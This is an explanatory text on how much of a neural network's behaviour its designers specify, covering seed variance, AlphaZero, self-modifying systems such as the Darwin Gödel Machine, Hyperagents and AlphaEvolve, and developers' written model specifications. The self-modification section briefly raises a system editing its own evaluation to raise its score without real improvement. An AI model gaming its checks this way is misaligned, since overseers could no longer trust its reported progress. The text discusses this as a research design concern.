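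So a network can generalise well without anyone narrowing the possibilities to suit the task. The designer did choose the spread of the starting weights, and a bad choice spoils the effect, but people used such networks for decades without knowing about their bias towards simplicity, let alone specifying it. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) points out that this bias improves generalisation when the data have structure and probably harms it when the data are closer to random.

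Dreyfus's argument about the word "correctly" was stronger. In these experiments, the right completion is the one the experimenters had in mind, and a simple rule that fits the examples may not be the rule people wanted.

### Behaviour from architecture alone

Gaier and Ha (2019), in *Weight Agnostic Neural Networks*, looked for networks that work without trained weights, to see how much an architecture can contribute. They gave every connection in a network the same weight, tried six values for it between −2 and 2, and averaged the network's scores. An evolutionary search then changed the structure by inserting a unit, adding a connection, or changing the function that turns a unit's total input into its output. The search ranked networks by average score and, most of the time, also by how few connections they had.

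They tested the best networks on three simulated tasks: swinging a pole upright on a moving cart, walking on two legs, and driving a racing car. The scores are averages over 100 trials, and higher is better.

| Network and weights | Pole | Walker | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved, one random weight shared by all connections | 515 | 51 | 375 |
| Evolved, a separate random weight for each connection | 57 | −46 | −69 |
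| Evolved, trained weights | 932 | 332 | 893 |
| Hand-designed, one random weight shared by all connections | 7 | −107 | −85 |
| Hand-designed, trained weights | 918 | 347 | 906 |

When all connections shared one random weight, the evolved networks performed moderately well, while the hand-designed ones failed. On handwritten digits, an evolved network using its best single weight reached 91.9 percent accuracy. That is about as good as a simple one-layer network with thousands of trained weights, though an ordinary convolutional network reaches 99.3 percent. The evolved networks fail when each connection gets its own random weight, because their structure depends on connections keeping consistent signs. Gaier and Ha once thought they had evolved networks that worked with separate random weights, but they then found a bug that was setting all the weights to the same number.

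These architectures came from an automated search rather than from a designer's understanding of poles or cars. For the pole task, the search scored nearly 200,000 candidate networks on the task itself. It put into the wiring the knowledge that training usually puts into the weights. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) reaches a similar result by starting with a standard architecture and random weights, then learning only which connections to keep, without changing any weights. An architecture can thus hold a large part of the solution even if no person specified that part.

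### What the data contribute

In large networks, the data might have so much influence that the designer's other choices hardly matter. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a strong version of this idea, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, as networks get better, their representations (the patterns of internal activity that encode their inputs) converge on a shared model of reality, even if the networks have different architectures and objectives and learn from different kinds of data, such as pictures and text.

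According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), the test is whether two models place the same items close together. If two networks both encode a dog near a wolf and far from a teapot, they are aligned, however different their weights are. If the hypothesis is true, much of what a trained network contains comes from the world rather than from its designer or chance.

Researchers have not settled how far the representations of different networks converge. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the trend towards similarity as striking, but finds no consensus on what the representations are converging to. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) calls the extent of the effect unclear, and concludes only that models trained for similar tasks sometimes converge in some way. It also discusses a possible cause other than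 the data, which is that training tends to find structurally simple representations. Two networks could then resemble each other because they share this bias, and their similarity would not show that the data had caused it.

A cleaner comparison keeps the data and architecture the same and changes only the random seed. If the data determined the behaviour, the networks should behave alike.

### What the seed changes

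A seed determines a network's random starting weights and the order in which it sees the training examples. Some training programs also use it to decide which units to switch off temporarily at each step, a technique called dropout. Nobody chooses a seed for the behaviour it will lead to, so differences in behaviour between networks that differ only in their seed show what the designer's other choices and the data did not determine.

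McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, started with BERT, a language model that Google had already trained on a large amount of text. They trained 100 copies further to decide whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and in the starting weights of the small final layer that gives the answer. On new examples similar to those used in training, all 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent, and any two gave the same answer 93.1 percent of the time on average.

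They then used a test designed to catch a shortcut. A model can do well on the training data by assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. This assumption fails when the subject and object are swapped, since "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 percent, depending on the seed. The models were reasonably consistent on five of the test's six main categories, and nearly all the variation was in the sixth, which includes the swapped sentences.

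This result also bears on Dreyfus's objection. The designers knew that grammar was what mattered, but neither the architecture nor the data forced the models to use it. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the training procedure can reach many solutions that look equally good, and that more consistent models may need stronger inductive biases. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gave the name "underspecification" to the general problem that the designer's choices and the usual tests do not single out one behaviour.

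Some of the variation between seeds is luck, because two equally good models will get slightly different scores on a limited set of questions. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) separates this luck from real differences by training BERT models 1,000 times each on another language task. For the smaller model, the error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but only an estimated 0.21 points reflected real differences. For the larger and less stable model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08. Luck with the questions is too small an effect to explain a range of 0 to 66 percent, but it could explain many of the small gaps that people report between models.

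McCoy's runs all began from the same trained BERT. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied 50 language models trained from scratch on the same collection of English text, with ten seeds for each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. At each size, average accuracy on multiple-choice questions was much the same across seeds, except for two of the largest models, whose loss had suddenly jumped during training.

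The individual answers were less stable. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is how often two models give the same answer and pₑ is how often they would do so by chance. A value of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. By the end of training, kappa was about 0.5. If two models would agree on a quarter of the questions by chance, that means they actually agreed on about five in eight. Their scores were almost equal, but they got different questions right.

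*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that some of the same models gave to each possible next word throughout training. Models with different seeds started out much alike, since they all gave every word about the same chance. They became more alike up to about step 256, while they were learning how common each word is. Between steps 256 and 2,000 they grew sharply apart as they started to use context. After that the larger models slowly became more alike again, but the smallest never did. Every model kept getting better at the same prediction task throughout, but models with different seeds improved in different ways.

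After training, the models agreed on common words and on grammatical words such as "the" and "of", but they disagreed more on rare words than they had before training. This fits the idea that plentiful examples can override the effect of the random seed, which matters most where examples are few. The largest of these models is tiny by current standards, and the trend with size suggests that seeds may matter less in bigger ones.

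A random seed affects training through the starting weights and the order of the data, and these two effects do not simply add up. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained five models with different starting weights, five with different data orders, and five with both. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 when only the weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. If the effects were independent and additive, varying both would have given about 0.0105. Five runs give a rough estimate, but the figures agree with earlier findings that a small disturbance from any source is enough to produce most of the variation.

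Studies from 2026 find that the importance of the seed depends on what one measures:

- *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) trained language models with three seeds in each of 96 configurations and tested them on 34 points of grammar. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap between the best and worst seed had a median of 0.020, and exceeded 0.160 in only a tenth of cases.
- *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that repeating a fine-tuning recipe with new seeds moved the results about twice as much as the error bar that researchers usually quote, which covers only the choice of test questions.
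- *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) examined how unevenly speech models treat different groups of speakers. The measure that varied most between seeds, which concerned accents, mainly followed the models' overall accuracy, and only 4 percent of its variance remained after allowing for that. For the study's main comparison, 81 percent remained.

### AlphaZero: what people supplied and what it learned

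In 2017 the company DeepMind announced AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) without training on human games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, say that it started with "no domain knowledge except the game rules". They also list exactly what they supplied, so AlphaZero is a good case for separating what the designers decided from what training decided.

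The designers gave the program perfect knowledge of the rules and a search method, Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations from the current position. For chess, its network took the board as a stack of 119 grids and gave a probability to each of 4,672 possible moves. The designers also set a maximum length for games and adjusted the amount of random exploration to the usual number of legal moves in each game. All other settings were the same for the three games, unless the rules required a difference.

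Learning went in a loop:

1. For a position, the network outputs a probability for each move, p, and a forecast of the result, v, between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win.
2. The search runs 800 simulations from that position, using the rules to work out where each move leads. It favours moves that the network rates highly and that it has not yet tried often. How often it tries each move gives a new set of probabilities, π, which is usually better than the network's first guess.
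3. The program picks a move using π and goes on playing both sides to the end of the game. The rules then give the result, z.
4. Training changes the weights, θ, to reduce the loss l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖². The first term penalises bad forecasts, the second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search, and the third keeps the weights small.
5. The improved network plays the next games.

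AlphaZero started by playing at random. It played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, using 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to play the games and another 64 to train the network. A single chip would have taken about five years to play that many games. After four hours, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion. The fully trained version played a 100-game match against Stockfish, winning 28 games, drawing 72 and losing none.

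AlphaZero's programmers did not specify that a queen is worth more than a pawn or that a king needs shelter, whereas Stockfish's programmers wrote such knowledge in by hand, along with a library of openings. AlphaZero independently discovered each of the twelve openings most popular with human players, and often played them. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) found that the network came to represent many human chess concepts as it trained. Since it had no human games to copy, those concepts must reflect something about chess and not just the habits of chess players. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) also finds features in AlphaZero's games that human games lack, and describes how four top grandmasters studied some of its concepts to learn from them.

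Marcus argues that DeepMind had oversold the learning. The team described its systems as starting *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate. Marcus treats what any system can do as a function of four things,

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

which are its built-in algorithms, built-in ways of representing things, built-in knowledge, and experience. On a true blank slate, r and k would be zero and a would be close to it. In AlphaZero none of them is. People wrote the tree search, the convolutional layers, the layout of the board and the rules, and the program learned none of these. Its predecessor AlphaGo Zero also had a built-in procedure that exploited the symmetry of the Go board, which the team left out for chess, where it would have done harm. For Marcus, the system shows the power of "building in the right stuff to begin with".

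As evidence, Marcus points to an earlier DeepMind system that learned Atari video games without built-in rules, a game-specific representation or tree search. Marcus suspects that DeepMind tried this system on Go and that it failed, and infers that AlphaGo's extra structure explains part of its success. The inference is plausible, but it depends on a guess about an experiment that nobody has reported.

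The AlphaZero results are better evidence, and some of them give Marcus less support. AlphaZero dropped the symmetry procedure even for Go, and still won 60 games to 40 against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. The team had also made other changes, but this built-in knowledge was evidently not essential. A simpler encoding of chess and shogi moves also gave almost the same results, though training was slightly slower.

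AlphaZero needed learning as well as search. Earlier chess programs that used Monte Carlo tree search were much weaker than programs like Stockfish. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, and won because its trained network directed the search to the most promising moves. The designers supplied nearly the same parts for all three games, but *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on chess cannot play Go well.

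The rules differed, and people supplied those too. But the rules of chess only define which moves are legal and what counts as winning. In principle they determine the best move in every position, yet after centuries of study nobody can work out all those moves from the rules. Marcus is right that AlphaZero depended on what people built in, but it doesn't follow that they specified how it plays. Any attempt to quantify how much of its play they specified has to account for the fact that it received no game records from outside.

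Later work further reduced what designers had to supply. DeepMind's MuZero, introduced in 2019, learned its own model of what each move leads to, whereas AlphaZero used the rules. MuZero played the same three games about as well as AlphaZero or better. It also played Atari games, although Marcus had expected a system that handled both kinds of game to need more built-in machinery than a system for either kind alone. MuZero still used a tree search that people had written.

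## How can a program modify itself if its rules are fixed?

As the AND neuron learned, its three stored numbers changed but its correction rule did not. Turing noticed that the idea of a learning machine seems paradoxical, because a machine's rules should completely describe how it will react, whatever its history. If the rules already cover every possible history, no history can change them, and it is hard to see what learning could change.

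Turing accepted that the complete rules never change. He described the rules that learning changes as "of a rather less pretentious kind, claiming only an ephemeral validity". After its third correction, the AND neuron fired whenever x₁ + x₂ − 1 was zero or more, which gives the answers for OR. By the end of the run it fired whenever 2x₁ + x₂ − 3 was zero or more, which gives the answers for AND. Both temporary rules came from a permanent one in the code, which combines the inputs with the numbers in memory and adjusts those numbers by a set amount after each mistake. The permanent rule covers every sequence of examples the neuron could receive.

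Turing adds that the reader may draw a parallel with the Constitution of the United States. Congress passes and repeals statutes under a Constitution that lays down how to do it. The parallel is imperfect, because Americans can amend the Constitution too, and could use the amendment procedure in Article V to change most of Article V itself. Even then, the habit among judges and officials of accepting the result as law would stay in place, as the hardware does when a program modifies itself.

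### The interpreter argument

Turing divides a digital computer into a store, which holds information, an executive unit, which carries out single operations such as addition, and a control, which makes the machine follow its instructions in the right order. The instructions are also kept in the store, as numbers. In Turing's example, 6809430217 means "add the number in position 6809 to the number in position 4302, and put the result back in position 4302". The final 17 is the code for this operation.

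Position 4302 may itself hold an instruction. Suppose it holds 2000300017, meaning "add the number in position 2000 to the number in position 3000", and position 6809 holds 1,000,000. When the machine obeys Turing's instruction, 2000300017 becomes 2001300017. The next time the control reaches position 4302, the machine will add the number in position 2001 instead of the one in position 2000. The program has rewritten one of its own instructions, a trick that programmers of early computers used for working through lists. The control has only fetched an instruction, had it carried out, and gone on to the next.

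The same holds for any program that rewrites itself. An interpreter is a program that reads another program and carries out its instructions. One step of its work is

(p′, d′) = F(p, d, i)

where p is the program as it now stands, d is the rest of the data, i is the current input, and p′ and d′ are the program and data after the step. The interpreter is F, and it stays the same even if p rewrites every line of itself. Such an F always exists for a program on a digital computer, because Turing's universal machine can mimic any machine that moves in jumps between definite states. Someone who looks at F sees a fixed program with changing data, while someone who looks at p sees a program that changes itself. Both are right, so a claim that a system modifies itself needs a stated level of description. The philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders attach the same condition to their notion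 of adaptability.

Counting a neuron's weights as rules may seem to make the definition of self-modification too broad. A program that counts visitors to a museum also stores a number that changes and affects its next output. If the weights are rules, perhaps the visitor count is too, and then every program with a memory modifies itself.

The objection is right that no sharp line separates a rule from a piece of data, but there are large differences of degree. A stored item is more like a rule if it can select among more kinds of response and applies to a wider range of inputs. The museum counter's visitor count ranks very low on both measures, since it affects later outputs only by making the next number one higher, as the programmer specified. The neuron's weights and bias can select any of 14 of the 16 possible tables for two on-off inputs (all but XOR and its opposite), and they also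 determine the response to inputs that were not used to set them. A stored program can select any table. The term "self-modifying" means little without a statement of what the system changes and what stays fixed.

### Kampis's objection

The Hungarian theorist George Kampis argued in *Self-Modifying Systems in Biology and Cognitive Science* (1991) that no computation is self-modifying in the full sense. The description of a computation fixes all its possible states in advance, and a run only moves from one of them to another. A living cell, by contrast, makes new components, such as proteins, which can interact in ways that did not have to be included in any earlier description of the cell. An observer then has to add new variables to keep describing the cell, and the old description does not determine which ones. Kampis concluded that an algorithm cannot capture this kind of change.

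One reply is that the cell also has fixed rules at a lower level. Its atoms obey the same physical laws before and after a new protein appears, and an observer needs a new variable for the protein only when describing the cell by its components. The same is true of programs. Nobody could have described the later history of Ray's Tierra without the word "parasite", though every parasite was a string of instructions that the computer could have held from the start. If a fixed lower level rules out self-modification in Tierra, it should also rule it out in the cell.

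Kampis could answer that people have the complete rules of Tierra, whereas nobody has a complete description of a cell at the level of atoms. This difference is real and explains why Bird and Layzell's evolved circuit could surprise its designers by acting as a radio, because their description of the hardware had no variable for radio waves. But it is a difference in what observers know, and it does not show that the cell's lowest-level rules change while the program's stay fixed.

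### From weights to learning rules

Ordinary training changes only a network's weights. People fix the architecture, the objective, the learning rule and usually the data. AlphaZero also influenced its own training data, because its changing weights helped produce the games it trained on next.

In 2002, Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen introduced NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), a genetic algorithm that evolves a neural network's structure along with its weights. It starts with networks that have only inputs and outputs, and its mutations can add a connection or insert a new neuron into an existing connection. The single neuron could never learn XOR because its architecture was fixed, but NEAT can add the neurons needed to learn it.

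Crossover is difficult when structures differ. If one network lists its neurons as A, B, C and another lists the same neurons as C, B, A, crossing them can give A, B, A, which has lost C. NEAT therefore numbers each new piece of structure when it first appears and uses the numbers to match corresponding parts. It also groups similar networks into species, so that a new structure has time to improve before it must compete with the whole population. The programmer still fixes the kinds of mutation, the measure of similarity and the fitness function. No single network rewires itself, so if anything here is self-modifying, it is the whole algorithm. Boden calls genetic algorithms self-modifying in this sense.

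**Mutation rates.** Evolution strategies, which Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel developed in Germany from the 1960s, are relatives of genetic algorithms that usually work on lists of ordinary numbers. In the self-adapting kind, each candidate x carries its own step size σ, which controls how far its offspring can stray from it. For a single number, an offspring gets

σ′ = σ × e^(τz₀) and x′ = x + σ′z₁

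where z₀ and z₁ are random draws from a bell curve centred on zero. If τ is 0.5, a draw of 1 for z₀ multiplies the step size by about 1.65, and a draw of −1 divides it by the same amount. The fitness function scores only x. Candidates with steps that are far too large keep overshooting, and those with tiny steps hardly improve, so both tend to leave fewer descendants. Good step sizes spread without anyone specifying them. The programmer does specify τ, which controls how fast the step sizes vary. Evolution could adjust τ as well, but then some further constant would have to control the changes in τ.

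Schmidgall (2021), in *Self-Replicating Neural Programs*, applied a similar idea to learning. Each program trained a neural network to output the program's own text. When the network succeeded, the program launched two offspring with small random changes to the learning rate and the size of the network. At most 16 programs could run at once, and each new one beyond that replaced the oldest, so programs that trained faster left more descendants. Over 500 programs, the average time to produce a copy fell from 175 seconds to 41. The learning rate rose from 0.001 to about 0.015, and the number of hidden neurons rose from 16 to about 31.

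Schmidgall stresses that there was no explicit fitness function, but a human-written supervising program enforced the limit and ended the oldest process, which was enough to favour speed. Only a few settings could change, and Schmidgall acknowledges that the general structure of the training stayed the same from one generation to the next.

In 1993 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a neural network that could in principle change its own learning rule. Extra inputs carry the current values of its weights, and extra outputs select one of those weights and alter it. The network can also alter the weights that control these outputs, so it can change how it changes itself. In 2022 Kazuki Irie, Schmidhuber and colleagues built a modern version, in which a single matrix of weights processes the input and, at every step, computes a change to itself and the size of that change. People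 still wrote the formula that applies the change and the ordinary training procedure that finds good starting weights.

Researchers can also leave the learning rule to a separate search. In 2025 Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in *Nature* a machine-discovered rule for reinforcement learning (learning from rewards). A second network served as the learning rule. It took an agent's experience as input and produced targets for the agent's outputs, which include its choice of actions and its predictions. Each update changed the agent's weights to move its outputs towards those targets. An outer procedure adjusted the second network so that agents trained with it would earn more reward across many environments. The resulting rule outperformed existing human-designed rules on a standard set of Atari games. An agent that uses the finished rule cannot change it. Only the discovery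 process changed the rule, and people had chosen the environments, the form of the second network and the outer procedure.

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Adam Zweiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced SEAL, a method that lets a language model write its own training material. Given a passage, the model might list the passage's implications. In some tasks it also chooses settings for the update, such as the learning rate. Ordinary training on this material then changes the model's weights. An outer loop tests the updated model on a task, keeps the material that improved its results, and trains the model to write more of that kind. The model therefore influences what it learns and sometimes how, but people fix the training algorithm, the test questions and the outer loop.

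### The Gödel machine's proof requirement

Source code is a much larger target, because it can contain all of these things at once. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, could rewrite any part of its own code. It takes its name from the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how mathematical statements can refer to themselves. The machine starts with code for its task and code that searches for proofs. It also has a set of axioms describing its hardware, its own program, its assumptions about the environment, and a utility function that defines success. It may carry out a rewrite only after proving that

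expected utility of switching now > expected utility of continuing to search

The right-hand side includes the chance of finding an even better rewrite later, so the proof has to show that waiting is not worthwhile. The same test applies to rewrites of the proof searcher. The machine could even replace the utility function that people chose at the start, but only after proving that the change was worthwhile by that function's standard.

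Requiring proof means the machine may have to pass over some useful rewrites, because Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that some true statements have no proof from a given set of axioms. The practical problem is worse. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out that most changes to a real AI system can't be proved helpful without restrictive assumptions. For example, a new testing tool might seem certain to help a program that writes code, but a tool tuned for one setup can confuse a program that works in another. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a paper on evolving optimisers, describes a feasible version of the machine as out of reach until powerful language-model agents arrived, and the systems that followed replaced proof with testing.

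### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine evolves coding agents. A coding agent is a language model together with the code that lets it read files, run commands and edit programs. The run begins with one simple agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. Each iteration goes like this:

1. Choose a parent from the archive, giving better odds to agents with high scores and few children.
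2. Give the records of a task that the parent failed to a separate language model, OpenAI's o1, which proposes one general improvement.
3. Have the parent make this improvement to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. Test the new agent on 10 programming tasks, and on more if it does well enough.
5. Add it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

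For step 1, an agent that solves a fraction α of its tasks and has n working children gets the weight

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

An agent that solves half its tasks and already has nine children gets a weight of 0.05. A childless agent that solves only a fifth gets 0.047, so it is almost as likely to become a parent. This helped in practice, as the best agent on one test descended from two that had scored below their own parents.

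Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 iterations on each of two tests. SWE-bench consists of real problems from Python projects, and Polyglot of programming exercises in several languages. They also ran versions with one part altered:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes every modification | 39.0% | 28.0% |
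| Best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Only the newest working agent survives | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The Polyglot figures come from a sample of 50 tasks. On the full set, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent.

The version in which the starting agent makes every modification is the most informative, because its modifier never improves. It gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system, and 14 on Polyglot, compared with 24. The remaining 10 or 11 points are the evidence that improved agents are better at making further improvements. That evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because a full SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while each of the cheaper versions cost about $10,000. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot gave similar results, though, averaging 40.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

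Nobody specified the improvements, which included viewing and replacing parts of a file instead of the whole file, making several attempts at a task, and using another call to a language model to pick the best attempt. Some of them also worked with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the older Claude model used in the run, the starting agent solved 19.0 percent of a SWE-bench sample and the evolved agent solved 59.5 percent. But on Polyglot, the evolved agent scored little more than a point higher than the starting agent with each of two other Claude models.

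Zhang and colleagues supplied a good deal of guidance. In the prompt for o1, they requested improvements that would work across many projects and forbade endless loops in the agent's code. They also included the hidden tests for the failed task, though they inspected the results and found no sign that agents had copied the answers. The language models' weights never changed, so the same model wrote the first and last edits.

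Later systems relax different parts of this design. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides the search by measuring how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. This addresses a weakness in the original, which uses an agent's own score to estimate its ability to produce better agents. The survey also describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while it works on a problem.

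### Hyperagents

The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents work on programming tasks, and modifying an agent is also a programming task, so an agent that gets better at programming should also get better at modifying itself. The method depends on this overlap, because getting better at writing poetry, for example, would not make an agent better at modifying itself. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by putting the code that does the task and the code that makes modifications into one program, which can edit all of its own code. The modifier starts with a one-sentence instruction to modify any part of the code.

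They tested the system on predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers, and on writing reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot. The scores below are medians of five runs on new tasks, and higher is better.

| System | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
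| Hyperagents with the starting modifier fixed | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The zero scores for paper decisions exaggerate the progress. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the early gain came from learning the right one. Hyperagents' lead over the hand-adapted system was not statistically significant, and on Polyglot they did about as well as the original system. But a fixed modifier was a much greater handicap here than in the 2025 experiments. A likely reason is that the older system's detailed prompt handled work that a hyperagent's modifier has to learn to do.

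The researchers then moved evolved hyperagents to the new task of grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, and stopped the modifier from changing. Within 50 iterations, the best agents improved from 0.0 to 0.630. Transferring only the evolved modifier gave almost the same gain, 0.620, but transferring only the task code gave 0.100. The modifiers had learned something general about making improvements. They had added features that the starting program lacked, including code for tracking scores from one generation to the next and a memory for recording which changes had worked and why.

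The advantage was mostly speed. When the modifiers could keep changing for 200 iterations, hyperagents that started from scratch on mathematics grading scored 0.610 and transferred ones scored 0.640, which is not a significant difference. Zhang and colleagues say their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

### AlphaEvolve

In Koza's genetic programming, a person writes the operators that mutate and combine programs. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) uses language models instead. The user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores the result. The system puts earlier programs and their scores into a prompt, a language model suggests edits, and the scoring function tests the new program. The system keeps promising programs in a database for later prompts. AlphaEvolve mostly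 rewrites its users' programs, but it can also evolve part of the wording of its own prompts.

The researchers tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75 percent and improved on it in about 20 percent. It also found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method needs 64, and the previous record of 49 had stood for 56 years. A run needs only thousands of samples from language models, compared with millions for an earlier system, FunSearch, but evaluating a single candidate can take around 100 hours of computing time.

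AlphaEvolve came closer to self-modification when it sped up the training of Google's Gemini models, which it runs on. It found a better way to divide up a calculation used in that training, which made the calculation 23 percent faster on average and cut Gemini's overall training time by 1 percent. Novikov and colleagues estimate that such gains take months to reach the next version of AlphaEvolve. Engineers put the new code into use and train the next model, so they are part of the system that modifies itself.

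A diagram in the AlphaEvolve paper assigns the "What?" to the human and the "How?" to the machine. Defining the "what" also took work. Mathematicians suggested many of the problems and advised on how to formulate them. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts spent many months finding the hidden constraints and the scoring rules that would steer AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions. They could not have written all of these down beforehand, because they discovered some only after seeing what the system produced.

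Later systems have made the method more widely available, but programmers still have to do this work. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system, matches or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies AlphaEvolve to software that computes with encrypted data, and there too a human programmer first supplies expert instructions, an example program and an evaluator.

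### What happens to the fixed part

The three systems leave different things to people:

| System | What it can rewrite | Outer loop | Evaluation | Underlying model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's tools, prompts and workflow | Archive, choice of parents, prompt for o1 | Programming tasks with tests | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o3-mini and o1, all unchanged |
| Hyperagents | The same, plus the code that makes modifications | Archive, choice of parents, number of iterations | Fixed tasks and scores in each domain | Unchanged language models |
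| AlphaEvolve | Marked parts of a user's program, and some of its own prompts | Database, assembly of prompts, order of steps | The user's scoring function | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pro, unchanged during a run |

The amount that stays fixed does not shrink as systems change more of themselves. The code that stayed fixed while the AND neuron learned fits on a page. The Darwin Gödel Machine changes more of itself, but its fixed part includes large language models, hundreds of test tasks and a secure environment for running untrusted code.

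The boundary between a program's fixed rules and the parts it can change has moved outward. People used to fix the mutation rate, then the learning rule, and then the code that modifies agents, but some systems can now change each of these. Zhang and colleagues describe hyperagents as part of this shift, and accept that "every implemented system has some fixed boundary", such as its hardware or its objective. Their design avoids an infinite regress, in which each modifier would need another above it, because one program can edit its own modifier. But the Python interpreter that runs this program stays the same.

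In preliminary experiments, hyperagents have also modified the rule for choosing parents. The evaluation is harder to hand over. The researchers kept it fixed partly because a system that could edit its own test could raise its score without getting better at anything. The Gödel machine requires a proof by the old standard before it adopts a new one. A system that relies on testing has no such proof, so it needs some test that it cannot change to give "improvement" a settled meaning.

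Most of the other fixed parts become more general. The Darwin Gödel Machine's prompt is full of programming advice, whereas the hyperagents' initial instruction applies to any task. The evaluation remains specific because people use it to state what they want from a particular run.

The language model is also a general, fixed part, but nobody wrote it line by line. It was produced by an earlier training run, in which data and chance determined much that the designers did not specify. When a hyperagent adds a memory to itself, the idea probably comes more from what the model learned in that earlier run than from the one-sentence instruction. A part that stays fixed during a run was therefore not necessarily specified by a person.

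## Do language models behave as their developers' written specifications say?

The truth table for AND gives the correct output for each of the four possible inputs. Nobody could write such a table for a language model, because users can type anything, so developers describe the behaviour they want in ordinary prose. Researchers have to test a model to find out whether it behaves as the document describes, and run further experiments to find out whether the document is the reason.

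OpenAI's current document, the Model Spec, dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the new version adds guidance on personal context and human oversight, and drops most of the detailed style advice. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the "chain of command" beneath these values. Nobody can override the hard rules, such as the one against helping a user make a bomb, but instructions can override defaults, so a user can ask for a roast despite a default against abuse.

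Anthropic published the current constitution for its model Claude in January 2026. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists "several Claude models" among its authors, so even the specification is partly a model's work. Mor, Abend and colleagues note in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that the constitution's 84 pages are written mainly for Claude, whereas OpenAI writes its Spec mainly for people.

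Microsoft AI released the first draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* in September 2026. It requires a model to abandon a task if the only way to finish is to break the rules. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) reports that Microsoft has not yet trained any current model on the draft and expects a revised version to guide development from 2027. The draft therefore states how Microsoft intends its models to behave, but does not yet explain how they behave.

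### How the text reaches a model

A behaviour document can affect a model at four stages, and at each stage people supply less of the material than the word "specification" suggests.

| Stage | What people write | What a model generates | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Most of the text, usually for other purposes | Some synthetic documents | Which of the many kinds of writer the model will resemble |
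| Fine-tuning on examples | The behaviour document and some model answers | Many of the prompts and answers | What to do in cases unlike the examples |
| Reinforcement learning | The document, the tasks and the grading instructions | The answers, and often the grades | Whatever the grader misses or misreads |
| Use | The developer's and user's instructions | Some instructions, when one model delegates to another | Conflicts and gaps between instructions |

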